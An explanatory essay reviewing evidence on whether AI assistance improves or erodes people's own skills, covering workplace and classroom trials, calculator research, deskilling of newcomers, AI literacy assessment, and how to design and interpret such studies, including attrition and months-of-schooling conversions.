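When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the gap in GitHub activity between more and less experienced programmers widened in favour of the experienced, according to a study of this natural experiment by Kreitmeir and Raschky that Cruces and colleagues cite. But a fall in output when workers lose access to AI doesn't mean that they have lost skill. A beginner who writes half as much code without ChatGPT may be as good a programmer as she would have been if it had never existed.

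The results fit better with the idea that skill depends on who does the hard step, the worker or the AI. The colonoscopy system spotted polyps for the doctors, and the programmers who scored worst had handed the coding or debugging to the AI. Senior patent lawyers still had to judge whether each suggestion was any good, and the final test measured how well they judged drafts. In Argentina, heavy AI users kept more skill if they had also spent time on the problem. Students also tend to learn less when a chatbot does the work they are tested on.

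Two studies don't fit this pattern. After a tutorial on professional writing, Lira and colleagues had one group practise with an AI writing tool and another without it. The AI group put in less effort but improved more. In the customer-support study, agents who followed the assistant's suggestions most closely also improved most. Perhaps people learn from copying when the copied work is a good example and they will soon have to write something similar. A support agent sends the same kind of reply many times a day, while a programmer may copy a solution once and never look at it again.

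The stage at which people use AI may matter as well. Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial that University of Minnesota professors ran with about 100 law students. Some used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset, and others used it only as a final editor. Early use helped students' later unaided work, but revising with AI sometimes hurt the stronger writers, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview with Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors. Students who get ideas from AI early still have to turn them into an argument, but good writers who accept its edits at the end may be replacing their own sentences with worse ones.

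Feedback could explain some of the results too. A support agent soon finds out whether a reply has helped the customer, but a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Fan describes a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues in which participants practised responding with empathy while AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 SD on most of the skills measured, far more than workers did in any of the workplace studies. The participants did the hard step themselves and the AI only commented on it, so the trial can't separate the benefit of feedback from that of practice.

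Feedback also has to be specific enough to use. In a semester-long trial of 329 students, also described by Fan, those who received direct advice had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with those who got only prompts to reflect on it. Beginners often couldn't turn the prompts into changes. This might help explain why some junior lawyers did well and others badly, since InFlow commented on their drafts but they had to know which comments to accept. Nobody has tested this explanation.

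According to Fan's review of the wider evidence, researchers have randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI tool, but not to how much of the thinking they do themselves, because they can't control what goes on in someone's head. The claim that doing the hard step protects skill is therefore a good guess that fits most of the evidence, rather than an established result. Larger datasets also support the claim, though they don't settle it. In competitive programming, where contests give each person a regularly updated rating, users who seemed to replace their own practice with AI improved less than others, while those who used it alongside their own practice did not improve less. These users chose how to practise, so other differences between them could explain the result.

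The samples are too small to decide between these explanations. Fan cites a review of 56 studies of AI and learning, which found that only 21 percent had the usual minimum number of participants. Comparing two groups' gains takes far more people than measuring one gain. Autor and colleagues had 91 lawyers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.45 SD difference between AI's effects on junior and senior lawyers, a trial would need about 620, with equal numbers of juniors and seniors and half of each group given AI.

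It would be most useful to know about beginners, because they have the most left to learn on the job. They also sent 13 more messages a week than executives six months after adopting OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Signal. The evidence on what beginners learn with AI comes from 24 junior lawyers, 52 programmers and a set of customer-support outages.

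## Does it matter what people can do without AI?

The studies of lawyers, programmers and doctors tested people with the AI switched off. Those tests matter only if unaided skill matters, and some people think it matters little compared with what a person and AI achieve together. Others think that people still need skills of their own, or that schools and employers should aim for skill with AI.

### Counting the person and the AI together

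In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps useful facts in a notebook. To visit a museum, Otto looks up the address, while a woman called Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so we should count it as part of his mind. This is called the extended mind thesis. If it is right, testing Otto without his notebook would be as odd as testing Inga without her memory.

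Clark has since applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he writes that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". Nobody thinks less of people for using writing or calculators, and AI will be just as available. An employer who wants good accounts should therefore test accountants with the tools they will have at work.

This view also suggests caution in interpreting studies in which people do worse after losing AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) separates depending on a tool from being changed by it. A short-sighted driver drives badly without her glasses, but the glasses haven't made her a worse driver. A control group that never had AI helps tell the two apart, because people whose own skill hasn't changed should score about the same as that group.

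According to *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025), the thesis counts an outside resource as part of someone's thinking only when it is constantly accessible, easy to retrieve and automatically endorsed. Otto, for example, believes his notebook without checking it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that generative AI fails the last condition, because users need to judge how far to trust each answer. Clark doesn't recommend blind trust either. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes his idea of "extended cognitive hygiene", habits for making sure that delegated thinking adds to a person's own abilities instead of weakening them.

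### Counting what people can do alone

People who care about unaided skill give three main reasons. The first is that somebody has to judge what the AI produces. An accountant can't notice that a chatbot has recorded a loan as income unless she knows the difference. The OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use reading skills and learning* (2026) reports declines in reading skills that this judgment requires, such as telling fact from opinion and evaluating information critically. Nobody has shown that AI caused those declines, but weaker reading skills would make AI's mistakes harder for pupils to catch.

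Another reason is that tools fail or go missing, as they did for the Polish doctors, the customer-support agents and Italy's programmers.

The last reason is that people need easy skills to learn harder ones. The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up* quotes an American government panel, which warned in 2008 that calculators would make pupils less fluent in arithmetic if they kept it from becoming automatic. A pupil who has to stop and work out 7 × 8 has less attention left for the algebra problem it appears in.

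These reasons hold even if AI doesn't make people less capable in general. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) reports Cash and colleagues' view that repeatedly handing an activity to AI may weaken that skill, but that this shouldn't be generalised to a broad decline in mental ability. An accountant who stops doing reconciliations may get worse at them but remain as good as ever at advising clients.

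### Counting how well people use AI

People who value skill with AI want to measure what a person contributes while using it, which neither an unaided exam nor a count of users would show. The Hechinger Report gives an older version of this argument, that calculators are everywhere, so using them well is part of being good at maths.

The European Commission and the OECD have a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists its four areas as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Few people would object to pupils learning any of these. The argument is mostly about the time this would take from reading or fractions, and about whether someone who is weak at reading or fractions can use AI well at all.

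### What happened with calculators

People who think unaided skill matters little often point out that schools once worried about calculators too. The evidence on calculators is fairly good. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) pooled 53 studies from 1984 to 2000 in which pupils used calculators in traditional maths teaching. The results depended partly on whether pupils could use calculators in the test.

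| | Calculators allowed in the test | No calculators in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Better in all grades and at all ability levels | Better for low-ability pupils and average high school pupils; no clear difference for high-ability pupils or average younger ones |
| Problem solving | Better in all grades and at all ability levels | Better in all grades |

The left column shows assisted performance and the right column unaided performance. Calculators raised assisted performance and didn't lower unaided performance. A later review, quoted in the Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, similarly found that calculators don't generally hinder arithmetic and that they slightly improve problem solving. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching* recommends that primary pupils use them regularly but not every day,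 and that older pupils have them more often so that they learn when not to use them.

The fear that calculators would ruin arithmetic was mostly wrong, at least in the short run. But Ellington found too little data on retention to reach a firm conclusion, and too little on transfer to analyse it at all. People who cite calculators to show that a tool does no lasting harm are relying on evidence with the same gap as the evidence on AI.

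The comparison with calculators also fails because a calculator does only the arithmetic. Suppose three shirts cost £24 and a pupil has to find the price of five. With a calculator, she still has to work out that she should divide by 3 and multiply by 5. She can paste the same question into a chatbot and copy the answer without reading either. That may be why pupils in the calculator studies kept their skills, while the Turkish pupils with GPT Base did worse in their exam.

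Students do hand over the harder parts. Fan cites Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations with its chatbot Claude, in which students most often asked it to create something (39.8 percent) or analyse something (30.2 percent). Almost half the conversations were direct requests with little further engagement. Fan argues that after earlier inventions, schools could move pupils on to thinking that machines couldn't do, but that it isn't clear what they would move them on to now. The conversations don't show whether these students learned less, though, and students who use Claude may differ from other students.

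A calculator's answers are also right almost every time, so pupils lose little by trusting it. Pupils in the calculator studies used the machine in lessons, whereas a chatbot is available at home late at night. The comparison with calculators therefore works best for AI that does a narrow step under a teacher's supervision, such as adding up a column of costs, and worst for AI that does the homework.

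### Newcomers who miss the practice

Experienced workers might gain from AI while the people meant to succeed them never become as good. Fan distinguishes people who use AI to apply a skill they already have from people who are still learning it. A senior accountant who gives her reconciliations to AI has already done thousands by hand, but her trainee hasn't.

If newcomers never learned a skill, that would be easy to miss. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of a skill someone once had, and notes that assessments can detect it because the person used to do better. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier score for comparison, and her work may look fine because AI helped produce it.

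A hypothetical example shows how long this could stay hidden. A profession has 100 accountants who would score 70 on average without AI. Each year, ten retire and are replaced by ten who trained with AI and score only 50 without it. AI initially adds 15 points to everyone's score.

| | Average score without AI | Average with AI, if AI never improves | Average with AI, if it adds 2 more points every year |
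|---|---|---|---|
| When AI arrives | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| After 5 years | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| After 10 years | 50 | 65 | 85 |

If AI never improves, the profession does better work than before for about seven years and then worse. If AI improves steadily, clients never notice anything, even though the accountants lose 20 points of unaided skill. Someone who measures the person and AI together would see no problem in the last column, but someone who cares about unaided skill would worry about whether the accountants could still catch the AI's mistakes in year ten.

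The example assumes that newcomers end up worse, which is the point in dispute. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) gives an economic reason why they might. Much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning she can't write it down, so novices learn it by working beside her. Novices usually can't pay for this or borrow against their future earnings, so they do routine tasks in exchange. When AI does those tasks more cheaply, the best experts need fewer novices. Ide shows that growth can then slow even if just as many novices have jobs, because more of them learn from weaker experts.

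Ide also describes how the opposite could happen. If AI cuts the time an expert spends supervising each piece of work, she may take on more work and more novices, and good practice would spread faster. Technologies that create new tasks for novices have a similar effect. The model doesn't establish which effect is larger.

Early employment figures fit the gloomier version better. According to several studies Ide cites, junior workers have done worse than senior ones in occupations more exposed to AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that, in payroll data, the decline is in jobs where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and that employers have reduced hiring rather than pay. But a fall in hiring doesn't show whether skills have changed, and nobody has yet tracked where the juniors who weren't hired went or what they learned there.

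Older workers could lose skill too, which would make things worse for newcomers. *The Capability Transfer* quotes Caosun and Aral's warning that once experienced practitioners deskill, "there are not enough left to train the next generation". *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes a similar case and predicts that the damage will first appear as a shortage of experienced people, long after output has risen. Both arguments are about what could happen, and neither is based on measurements of a profession where it has happened.

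The direct evidence on learning comes from a small set of experiments. Fan's table of studies includes eight randomised trials, most of them with students, and several have already come up, including the Turkish and Middlebury trials. In another, with 117 students, those who had ChatGPT wrote better essays than those who didn't, but there was no detectable difference in what they had learned. A trial by Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days later, an unusually long delay for this kind of research. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way, which is a large loss.

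Only one of the eight studies looked at professionals, and none followed newcomers for years. Fan found the studies by following citations and searching for particular topics, which can miss contrary results. For instance, the table omits the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials, where pupils gained. Fan claims only that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding newcomers' skills across the population, and that seems right.

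The customer-support study is the best evidence against the argument. Agents still finished chats faster when the assistant was down, so they may have learned from AI some of the expertise that Ide's novices could get only by working with an expert. But support chats are short and repetitive, and a trainee auditor may need to see a whole year's accounts go wrong before she understands why.

### How people test skill with AI

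Asking people how good they are with AI is the cheapest method, and most existing instruments do this, according to *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), but it doesn't seem to work well. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between people's self-ratings and their results on objective tests. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), students who rated their own AI literacy higher tended to do worse on five multiple-choice questions, with a correlation of −0.39. The figures imply only about a dozen students, so chance could easily explain the correlation. The questions also covered terms such as "tokens" and "few-shot prompting", and someone who knows what a token is can still accept a wrong answer from an AI.

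The most ambitious test is planned for 2029, when PISA will include an assessment of media and AI literacy. ACER, the Australian research organisation running that round, says more than 90 countries and economies will take part. *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the plan and covers five competences: acting ethically and responsibly, finding and using content, analysing and evaluating it, participating and collaborating, and creating. Half the testing time would go to evaluating and creating.

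Pupils would answer short questions and work through longer tasks with simulated tools such as a browser, a chat window and an AI system. In one short task, "To Use AI or Not?", pupils consider situations such as practising a concept and choose those in which they would use a chatbot. In others, they judge whether an image is AI-generated or check a claim against several sources. The longer tasks are included because, according to the draft, pupils' answers to an abstract question may differ from what they would actually do.

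This assessment would observe how 15-year-olds behave in a simulation, which is much better than asking them to rate themselves. Its main weakness as a measure of skill with AI is its breadth. Pupils could also earn credit for spotting phishing emails, tidying files or making memes, so a country's overall score would mix AI skills with general computer skills. The right answer to "To Use AI or Not?" is also debatable, since using a chatbot to practise a concept could help or harm a pupil depending on what she asks it to do.

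Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) studies real use instead. Anthropic had its own AI models check 9,830 conversations with Claude for 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or questioning Claude's reasoning. The conversations came from one week in January 2026, and all had several exchanges. In 85.7 percent of them, the user built on earlier answers rather than accepting the first one. Those conversations contained about twice as many of the other behaviours as the remaining conversations.

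When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or code, users gave more detailed instructions but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Perhaps polished work looks as if it needs no checking. Users may also have run the code or shown the document to a colleague, which Anthropic couldn't see.

The index counts habits and doesn't assess whether the work came out right. A user who corrects Claude five times because her first request was muddled shows plenty of "iteration", while an expert who sees at a glance that an answer is correct shows none. Anthropic acknowledges that people may check things in their heads. It can't observe 13 of the 24 behaviours it lists, including being honest about AI's role in the work.

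A test with planted errors comes closer to measuring what an employer wants to know. The PISA draft suggests one in which pupils would distinguish accurate AI responses from erroneous or manipulative ones. Lawyers in one of the workplace studies had a similar task, correcting a flawed patent draft, but they did it without AI.

Such a test can mislead if it counts only the errors people catch. Suppose a firm shows trainees 20 AI-written entries, 10 of them wrong. Ana flags 9 of the wrong entries and 1 of the right ones, while Ben flags all 20. Ben catches 10 errors and Ana 9, even though Ben has not told right entries from wrong ones. Counting every correct decision, including leaving a right entry unflagged, gives Ana 18 out of 20 and Ben 10.

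Trainees who know that errors are coming will also look harder for them than usual, so a better test would hide a few errors in their normal work. Even then, the score would depend on both how wary they are of AI and how well they know bookkeeping. Giving the same trainees a bookkeeping test without AI would help to separate the two, since people who know equally well how to record a loan may differ in how often they check the AI's work.

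### Different measures for different work

For foundational skills such as reading, arithmetic and the basics of a trade, the relevant measure is how well people do without help on a delayed test. People need these skills to learn other things and to make sense of what an AI tells them. Schools needn't keep AI out of lessons, since pupils in the calculator studies used calculators and kept their arithmetic skills. But a school can't find out whether pupils can read by marking work they did with a chatbot.

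A firm that has people supervise AI needs to know how many of the AI's errors they catch, which is hard to see from the joint accuracy of person and AI. If AI processes 1,000 invoices and gets 950 right, a supervisor who approves everything ends up with 95 percent accuracy, and one who catches 40 of the 50 mistakes ends up with 99 percent. The results differ by only four points, though one supervisor caught 80 percent of the errors and the other caught none. As AI improves, this gap shrinks, and the employer is even less likely to notice who is paying attention. Tests of unaided knowledge can also give early warning that people may soon be unable to supervise.

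For work that people can hand over entirely to AI, it is enough to measure the quality and cost of the joint result. Hardly anyone needs to work out square roots by hand, for example. But a good average score does not by itself show that a job belongs in this group. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues for measuring reliability over the length of the task. An AI that gets 99 percent of steps right, with independent errors, would finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

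The same task can also belong in different groups for different people. A senior accountant can safely leave invoice sorting to AI, but her trainee may learn what a suspicious invoice looks like by doing it. A firm that measures only the joint result would give the task to AI for both of them.

Better data would settle some of these questions, such as how much trainees lose by not sorting invoices or how often hospital systems fail. It wouldn't settle how much delay or extra expense today's clients should accept so that future employees can become good at their jobs, or whether some abilities are worth having when a machine is better at them. Someone may want to write her own letters, or find her way across a city without a phone, for reasons unrelated to how good the letter is or when she arrives. Adults can mostly make that choice for themselves, but schools have to make it for children.

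## How can a study show whether AI made its users more competent?

Most trials so far answer only part of this question. The Turkish maths trial tested pupils without AI, but only on the same day they practised. The patent lawyers reviewed a draft alone after three months, but nobody asked them to write one alone. Earlier studies have already used nearly every element a fuller study would need, so the hard part is combining them and keeping people in the trial until the end.

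### The parts of the study

Suppose a college teaches bookkeeping to 1,000 adults and wants to know whether an AI assistant would make them better bookkeepers. The college first gives everyone a baseline test without AI. The lottery that decides who gets the assistant can leave one group slightly ahead by luck, and baseline scores let the college spot this and adjust for it. They also make later comparisons more precise, because people who score well at the start tend to score well at the end.

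The college then offers the assistant to 500 people chosen by lottery. The lottery rules out selection bias, provided the other 500 don't get the assistant some other way. At Middlebury College, Contractor and Reyes put their two groups in separate computer labs, with proctors watching for rule-breaking. They advertised the trial as "a study on learning", without mentioning AI, so that it wouldn't mainly attract enthusiasts.

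Next, everyone does the same exercise, but only the 500 may use the assistant. This measures the assisted gain. Although the college cares about lasting skill, it needs this measurement to interpret a poor result later. Without it, the college couldn't tell whether the assistant was useless or had helped people a great deal without teaching them anything.

Straight afterwards, everyone takes a test without AI, which separates what the learners can do from what the software did for them. Somebody has to supervise the test to make sure nobody uses AI. On the ALEKS maths platform, success on word problems rose in unsupervised tests but fell in supervised ones.

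Three months later the college tests everyone again, with new questions, to see how much of their learning has lasted. Learners who expect this test may cram for it. The Middlebury students didn't know that their second session would include tests, and only 5 percent had looked up anything about their topic between sessions. They also had a good reason to come back, since they earned $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both.

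Some of the questions should be of a kind the course never covered. These transfer problems help rule out that learners only remember particular answers, as people in the Argentine business trial may have done.

Finally, everyone, including the control group, checks a set of accounts with the same assistant, which the college has set up to make occasional mistakes. A learner might become a better bookkeeper but also come to trust AI too much, and none of the other tests would detect that excess trust. The control group needs some practice with the assistant first, or the task will partly measure who has used it before.

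### From raw scores to effects

Suppose 200 of the 500 people offered the assistant use it, which is a take-up of 40 percent, and nobody in the control group does. The college marks everything out of 100 and gets these averages:

| | Control group | Offered AI | Difference | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline test, no AI | 45 | 45 | 0 | |
| Exercise, AI for those offered it | 60 | 68 | +8 | +20 |
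| Test straight afterwards, no AI | 58 | 62 | +4 | +10 |
| Test after three months, no AI | 52 | 54.4 | +2.4 | +6 |
| Transfer problems after three months, no AI | 40 | 41 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Checking task, everyone has a faulty AI | 70 | 69.2 | −0.8 | −2 |

The "Difference" column shows the intention-to-treat effect, and the last column shows that effect divided by the take-up of 0.4. Users therefore had an assisted gain of 20 points and a retained gain of 6 points after three months, which means they kept 30 percent of the gain.

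The 2.4-point figure is the relevant one for a college deciding whether to buy 1,000 licences, and the 6-point figure for a learner deciding whether to use the assistant.

The share of the gain that lasts depends on the starting point. It is 60 percent (6 ÷ 10) when measured from the first unaided test instead of the exercise. It also depends on the unit. At Middlebury, the gain shrank more in percentage points than in standard deviations.

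Even with 1,000 learners, the results are not very precise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, the margin of error on each difference is about 2.5 points either way, so a retained effect of 2.4 could be due to chance. Adjusting for baseline test scores cuts the margin to about 1.8 points if their correlation with later scores is 0.7. The retained gain among users is then 6 points, give or take 4.4. The small drop on the checking task could still easily be due to chance.

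The college could also go wrong by comparing people who used the assistant with people who didn't. Suppose the users average 62.5 after three months and the non-users 49. The 13.5-point gap is more than twice the true effect of 6 points, because the people who chose to use the assistant would have averaged 56.5 without it.

### Choices that change the answer

The example of Maple and the human tutor showed that a different comparison group can turn a gain into a loss. The usual class is the right comparison for most buyers, since it is what their learners would otherwise have. If AI comes with extra hours, as it did in Nigeria, a third group should get the same hours without AI.

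Researchers also have to decide whether to fix study time, as the Middlebury trial did. Its survey platform moved students on after 35 minutes, and anyone who finished the whole session early had to wait, so nobody could leave sooner by rushing. Letting learners stop when they like is closer to what happens with homework, but researchers should then record how long each person studies. Otherwise, a learning loss could mean either that the AI taught badly or that people spent less time studying.

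A study's result can depend as much on the choice of test as on the AI. Researchers who write their own test usually include what their programme taught, so the programme tends to do well on it. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analysed 54 results from 32 education trials. Effects were 0.14 SD larger on researcher-made tests than on independent ones. That difference is larger than the median effect of an education programme in Kraft's review.

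One cause is that a few questions can account for much of the measured effect. Gilbert and Soland cite a reanalysis of 15 trials in which dropping a single question cut one programme's effect by 40 percent. But an independent test may cover so much other material that it misses a real gain. The college could use both its own questions on the course and a professional body's bookkeeping exam, and publish the results for each question.

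### The Medly trial and its missing pupils

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* has most of the early parts of this design. Medly is an AI tutoring platform for science GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils in Years 9 and 10, mostly aged 13 to 15, took a baseline test, then software randomly assigned each of them to Medly or to a control group. The Medly group did one 30-minute activity a week for four weeks, on a topic they had already studied in class. The control group spent the same time revising however they liked. Some of them probably used other revision websites, so the trial measured what Medly adds to ordinary revision.

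On a final test worth 35 marks, the Medly group averaged 13.95 and the control group 11.39. The difference of 2.56 marks is 0.33 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.18 to 0.48.

However, 929 pupils took the first test and only 644 took the last one. The Medly group lost 27.7 percent of its pupils and the control group lost 33.2 percent. The What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Standards Brief for Attrition*, from the US Department of Education, explains that when such losses, called attrition, differ between groups, the groups may no longer be comparable, even if a lottery formed them.

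Nobody knows how the missing Medly pupils would have scored, but the table shows how much they could matter. It combines the published averages and drop-out rates with different guesses about their scores.

| If the missing pupils... | Effect in marks | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
| would have gained as much as those who stayed | 2.6 | 0.33 |
| would all have scored 11.4, with or without Medly | 1.9 | 0.24 |
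| would have averaged 8.4 in the Medly group and 11.4 in the control group | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| would have averaged 8.4 in the Medly group and 14.5 in the control group | 0 | 0 |

For the true effect to be zero, the missing control pupils would have to outscore the missing Medly pupils by about 6 marks, a gap more than twice the size of the measured effect and in the opposite direction. That would take an odd pattern, such as strong pupils skipping the test in the control group and weak pupils skipping it in the Medly group.

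*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) uses a less arbitrary method to study a job training programme where researchers could see wages only for people who had found work. The method removes people from the group that kept more of its members until both groups have kept the same share. For Medly, that would mean removing about 7.6 percent of its finishers, or 25 of 332 pupils. Removing the 25 highest scorers gives the lowest plausible effect, and removing the 25 lowest scorers gives the highest. If scores follow a bell curve, the effect lies between a little under 0.2 SD and a little under 0.5 SD. Also allowing for chance would bring the bottom of that range close to zero.

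This range applies only to pupils who would have taken the final test in either group. It also depends on Medly having affected drop-out in one direction only, as the World Bank's Development Impact blog explains. Here, that means every control pupil who took the final test would also have taken it if given Medly. That may not be quite true. Teachers reported trouble with logging in and using Medly on phones, and a pupil who would have revised from a book might have given up.

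By some official standards, dropout in the Medly study differed too much between the groups. The US Office of Population Affairs (2023) accepts a gap of at most about 4 percentage points when 30 percent of people drop out overall, and the gap in the Medly study was 5.5 points. The What Works Clearinghouse applies the stricter of its two limits when the programme itself is likely to affect who leaves.

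Attrition may bias results less than these limits suggest. *Missing, presumed different* used official records to find later results for pupils who had dropped out of 10 English education trials. The typical bias was 0.015 SD and the largest was 0.034. A bias of that size would lower Medly's effect only to about 0.30. It is also somewhat reassuring that Medly's effects in physics and chemistry were almost the same (0.31 and 0.32 SD), although physics lost 38 percent of its pupils and chemistry only 21 percent.

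Medly probably helped pupils on this test, though the gain could be much smaller than 0.33 SD. The test itself is a bigger concern, because an AI marked the answers and teachers checked them, without independent markers who didn't know which group each pupil was in. Pupils weren't tested again later, and Medly paid for the evaluation.

The trial's random comparison deserves more weight than its usage data. Selection bias could explain why, among pupils with Medly, each extra question answered was associated with 0.18 more marks, and why the estimated effect grew when the analysis included only pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions.

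### How a standard deviation becomes months of school

Companies and ministers rarely announce a gain of 0.33 SD. They prefer "months of progress" or "years of schooling", using a simple conversion:

**Extra years of schooling = effect in SD ÷ SD that pupils normally gain in a year**

The difficulty is finding the normal yearly gain, since few places give pupils of different ages a test on one common scale.

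In *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, Evans and Yuan (2019) estimated how many years of schooling correspond to one standard deviation (SD) in reading scores. They compared urban adults in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam who had completed different numbers of years at school, up to twelve. Each additional year was associated with reading scores 0.15 to 0.21 SD higher, depending on the method, so one SD corresponded to 4.7 to 6.8 years. In Finland and Texas, pupils gained about 0.3 SD a year, so one SD corresponded to only 3.3 years.

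English schools often use a different conversion. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2023) counts an effect of 0.27 to 0.35 SD as four months of progress, and one of 0.96 to 1.00 as twelve. Here is Medly's 0.33 SD under each conversion:

| Conversion | Normal gain in a year | 0.33 SD becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Education Endowment Foundation | about 1 SD | 4 months |
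| Finland or Texas | 0.3 SD | 1.1 years |
| Five countries, higher estimate | 0.21 SD | 1.6 years |
| Five countries, lower estimate | 0.15 SD | 2.2 years |

The Nigerian after-school programme's headline gain of 0.31 SD converts to 1.5 to 2.1 years with Evans and Yuan's figures, but to four months with the English table. A reader who saw "two years" for Nigeria and "four months" for Medly might think the Nigerian programme was six times as effective, although the two effects are nearly the same size.

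The conversion also depends on pupils' age. On American reading tests, pupils typically gain about 1 SD between the ends of grades 1 and 2, but only about 0.2 SD between the ends of grades 9 and 10. The same effect can therefore equal a few months of learning for a 7-year-old and well over a year for a 16-year-old. When pupils normally gain almost nothing in a year, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result can be implausibly large.

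Researchers who want a big number can therefore easily manipulate the figure by choosing a convenient benchmark, as the American testing organisation NWEA warns in *Guidelines for selecting benchmarks to calculate months of learning*. The starting point can also confuse readers. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) describes how an effect of 0.13 SD might appear as "1.22 years of learning in just one school year". Only 0.22 of a year is extra, since pupils would have learned the rest anyway.

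Eedi announced that its maths platform had delivered two months of additional progress in a trial. In a press release about the same 2,901 pupils, Eedi (2025) reported two to four months. Neither headline gives the number of marks pupils gained.

Evans and Yuan want a figure that a finance minister can understand, and a World Bank blog post about their paper points out that health researchers' measures of lost years of life also rest on strong assumptions. These are reasonable grounds for using the conversion as a rough guide within one country, but much weaker grounds for comparing programmes that use different tests.

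Effect sizes also depend on how spread out the scores are. Rossiter and Evans (2026) measured how much in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, using 197 studies in low- and middle-income countries. According to the summary in the Center for Global Development's *A Standard Deviation of What?*, reading one more word a minute corresponded to anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 SD. Tiny gains look especially large where most children score zero. One programme in Nigeria reported 0.42 SD for a gain of a third of a word a minute, while one in Colombia reported 0.17 SD for a gain of five words a minute.

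Only 23 percent of the papers gave both the raw gain and the effect size. A study of AI should report both, along with the share of people who reached a useful threshold. In the bookkeeping trial, that threshold might be balancing a month's accounts without help.

### Cheaper designs

Not every organisation can keep AI from half its people for months. One that can't give everyone AI at once could draw lots for who gets it first, as Peru did with its school laptops. The groups still waiting act as the control group, and nobody misses out permanently. If offices get an assistant six months apart, the employer should test everyone in the fifth month, before the second office gets it. A staggered roll-out can't show what happens over several years, because once the last office has the assistant, nobody is left to compare with.

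A trial can also give AI to some year groups in a school and not others. Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, tested an AI maths tutor with pupils in Years 2 to 5. In each half of the trial, some year groups used the tutor and others acted as controls. For example, one set of schools might give it to Years 2 and 4, and another set to Years 3 and 5. The researchers can then compare Year 2 pupils who have the tutor with Year 2 pupils who don't. Every school gets the tutor for some of its pupils, which probably makes schools more willing to join. However, pupils or teachers in the control years might pick up ideas from those using the tutor.

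Free chatbots are already available to anyone with a phone, so researchers can't use a lottery to decide who has access. They can instead randomly choose whom to encourage to use one. Suppose 30 percent of a firm's staff use a chatbot, and inviting a random half to a demonstration raises use in that half to 50 percent. If the invited half later scores an average of 1 point higher than the other half on an unaided test, the effect on people who started using the chatbot because of the invitation is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 points.

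This works only if the demonstration changes scores just by getting people to use the chatbot. If it also taught bookkeeping, the estimate would mix the effect of that teaching with the effect of the chatbot. Dividing by 0.2 also makes the margin of error five times as wide, so the firm would need about 25 times as many people to match the precision of a trial where everyone in one group used AI and nobody in the other did. Encouragement is a good design for a ministry that can text a million people, but an office of 80 is too small for it.

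Short repeated trials give results sooner. In the Medly trial, teachers ran the tests in their own classes while a platform called WhatWorked Teachers chose the groups and analysed the scores. The Education Endowment Foundation's WhatWorked Teachers project, which finished in November 2025, used a £40,000 grant to explore whether teachers in 15 primary schools could run such trials themselves.

If four trials as large as Medly's measured the same true effect, combining them would roughly halve the margin of error, to about 0.08 SD either way. But repetition doesn't remove a bias that all the trials share, such as a test that suits the product. Trials lasting a few weeks also can't show what people remember months later unless researchers test them again. And a company that runs ten short trials could publish only the three with the best results, so it should register all of them in advance.

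Some studies don't need a lottery. The ALEKS researchers used the platform's existing records to compare problems a student could easily paste into a chatbot with problems that were hard to give to one. A firm could similarly compare tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly, as long as the firm tests staff on both under supervision. This design works only while AI remains bad at the tasks chosen for the second group. AI can now read graphs and operate web pages much better than in 2022, so a comparison that was good then may already be out of date.

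### When the AI changes before the trial ends

AI companies may release several models in the time it takes to run one careful trial and publish it. The Turkish pupils used GPT-4 in 2023, so their results come from a chatbot that hardly anyone would choose today. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* calls this "intervention drift", a term that also covers changes to the interface, the lessons or the way the software gives feedback during a trial.

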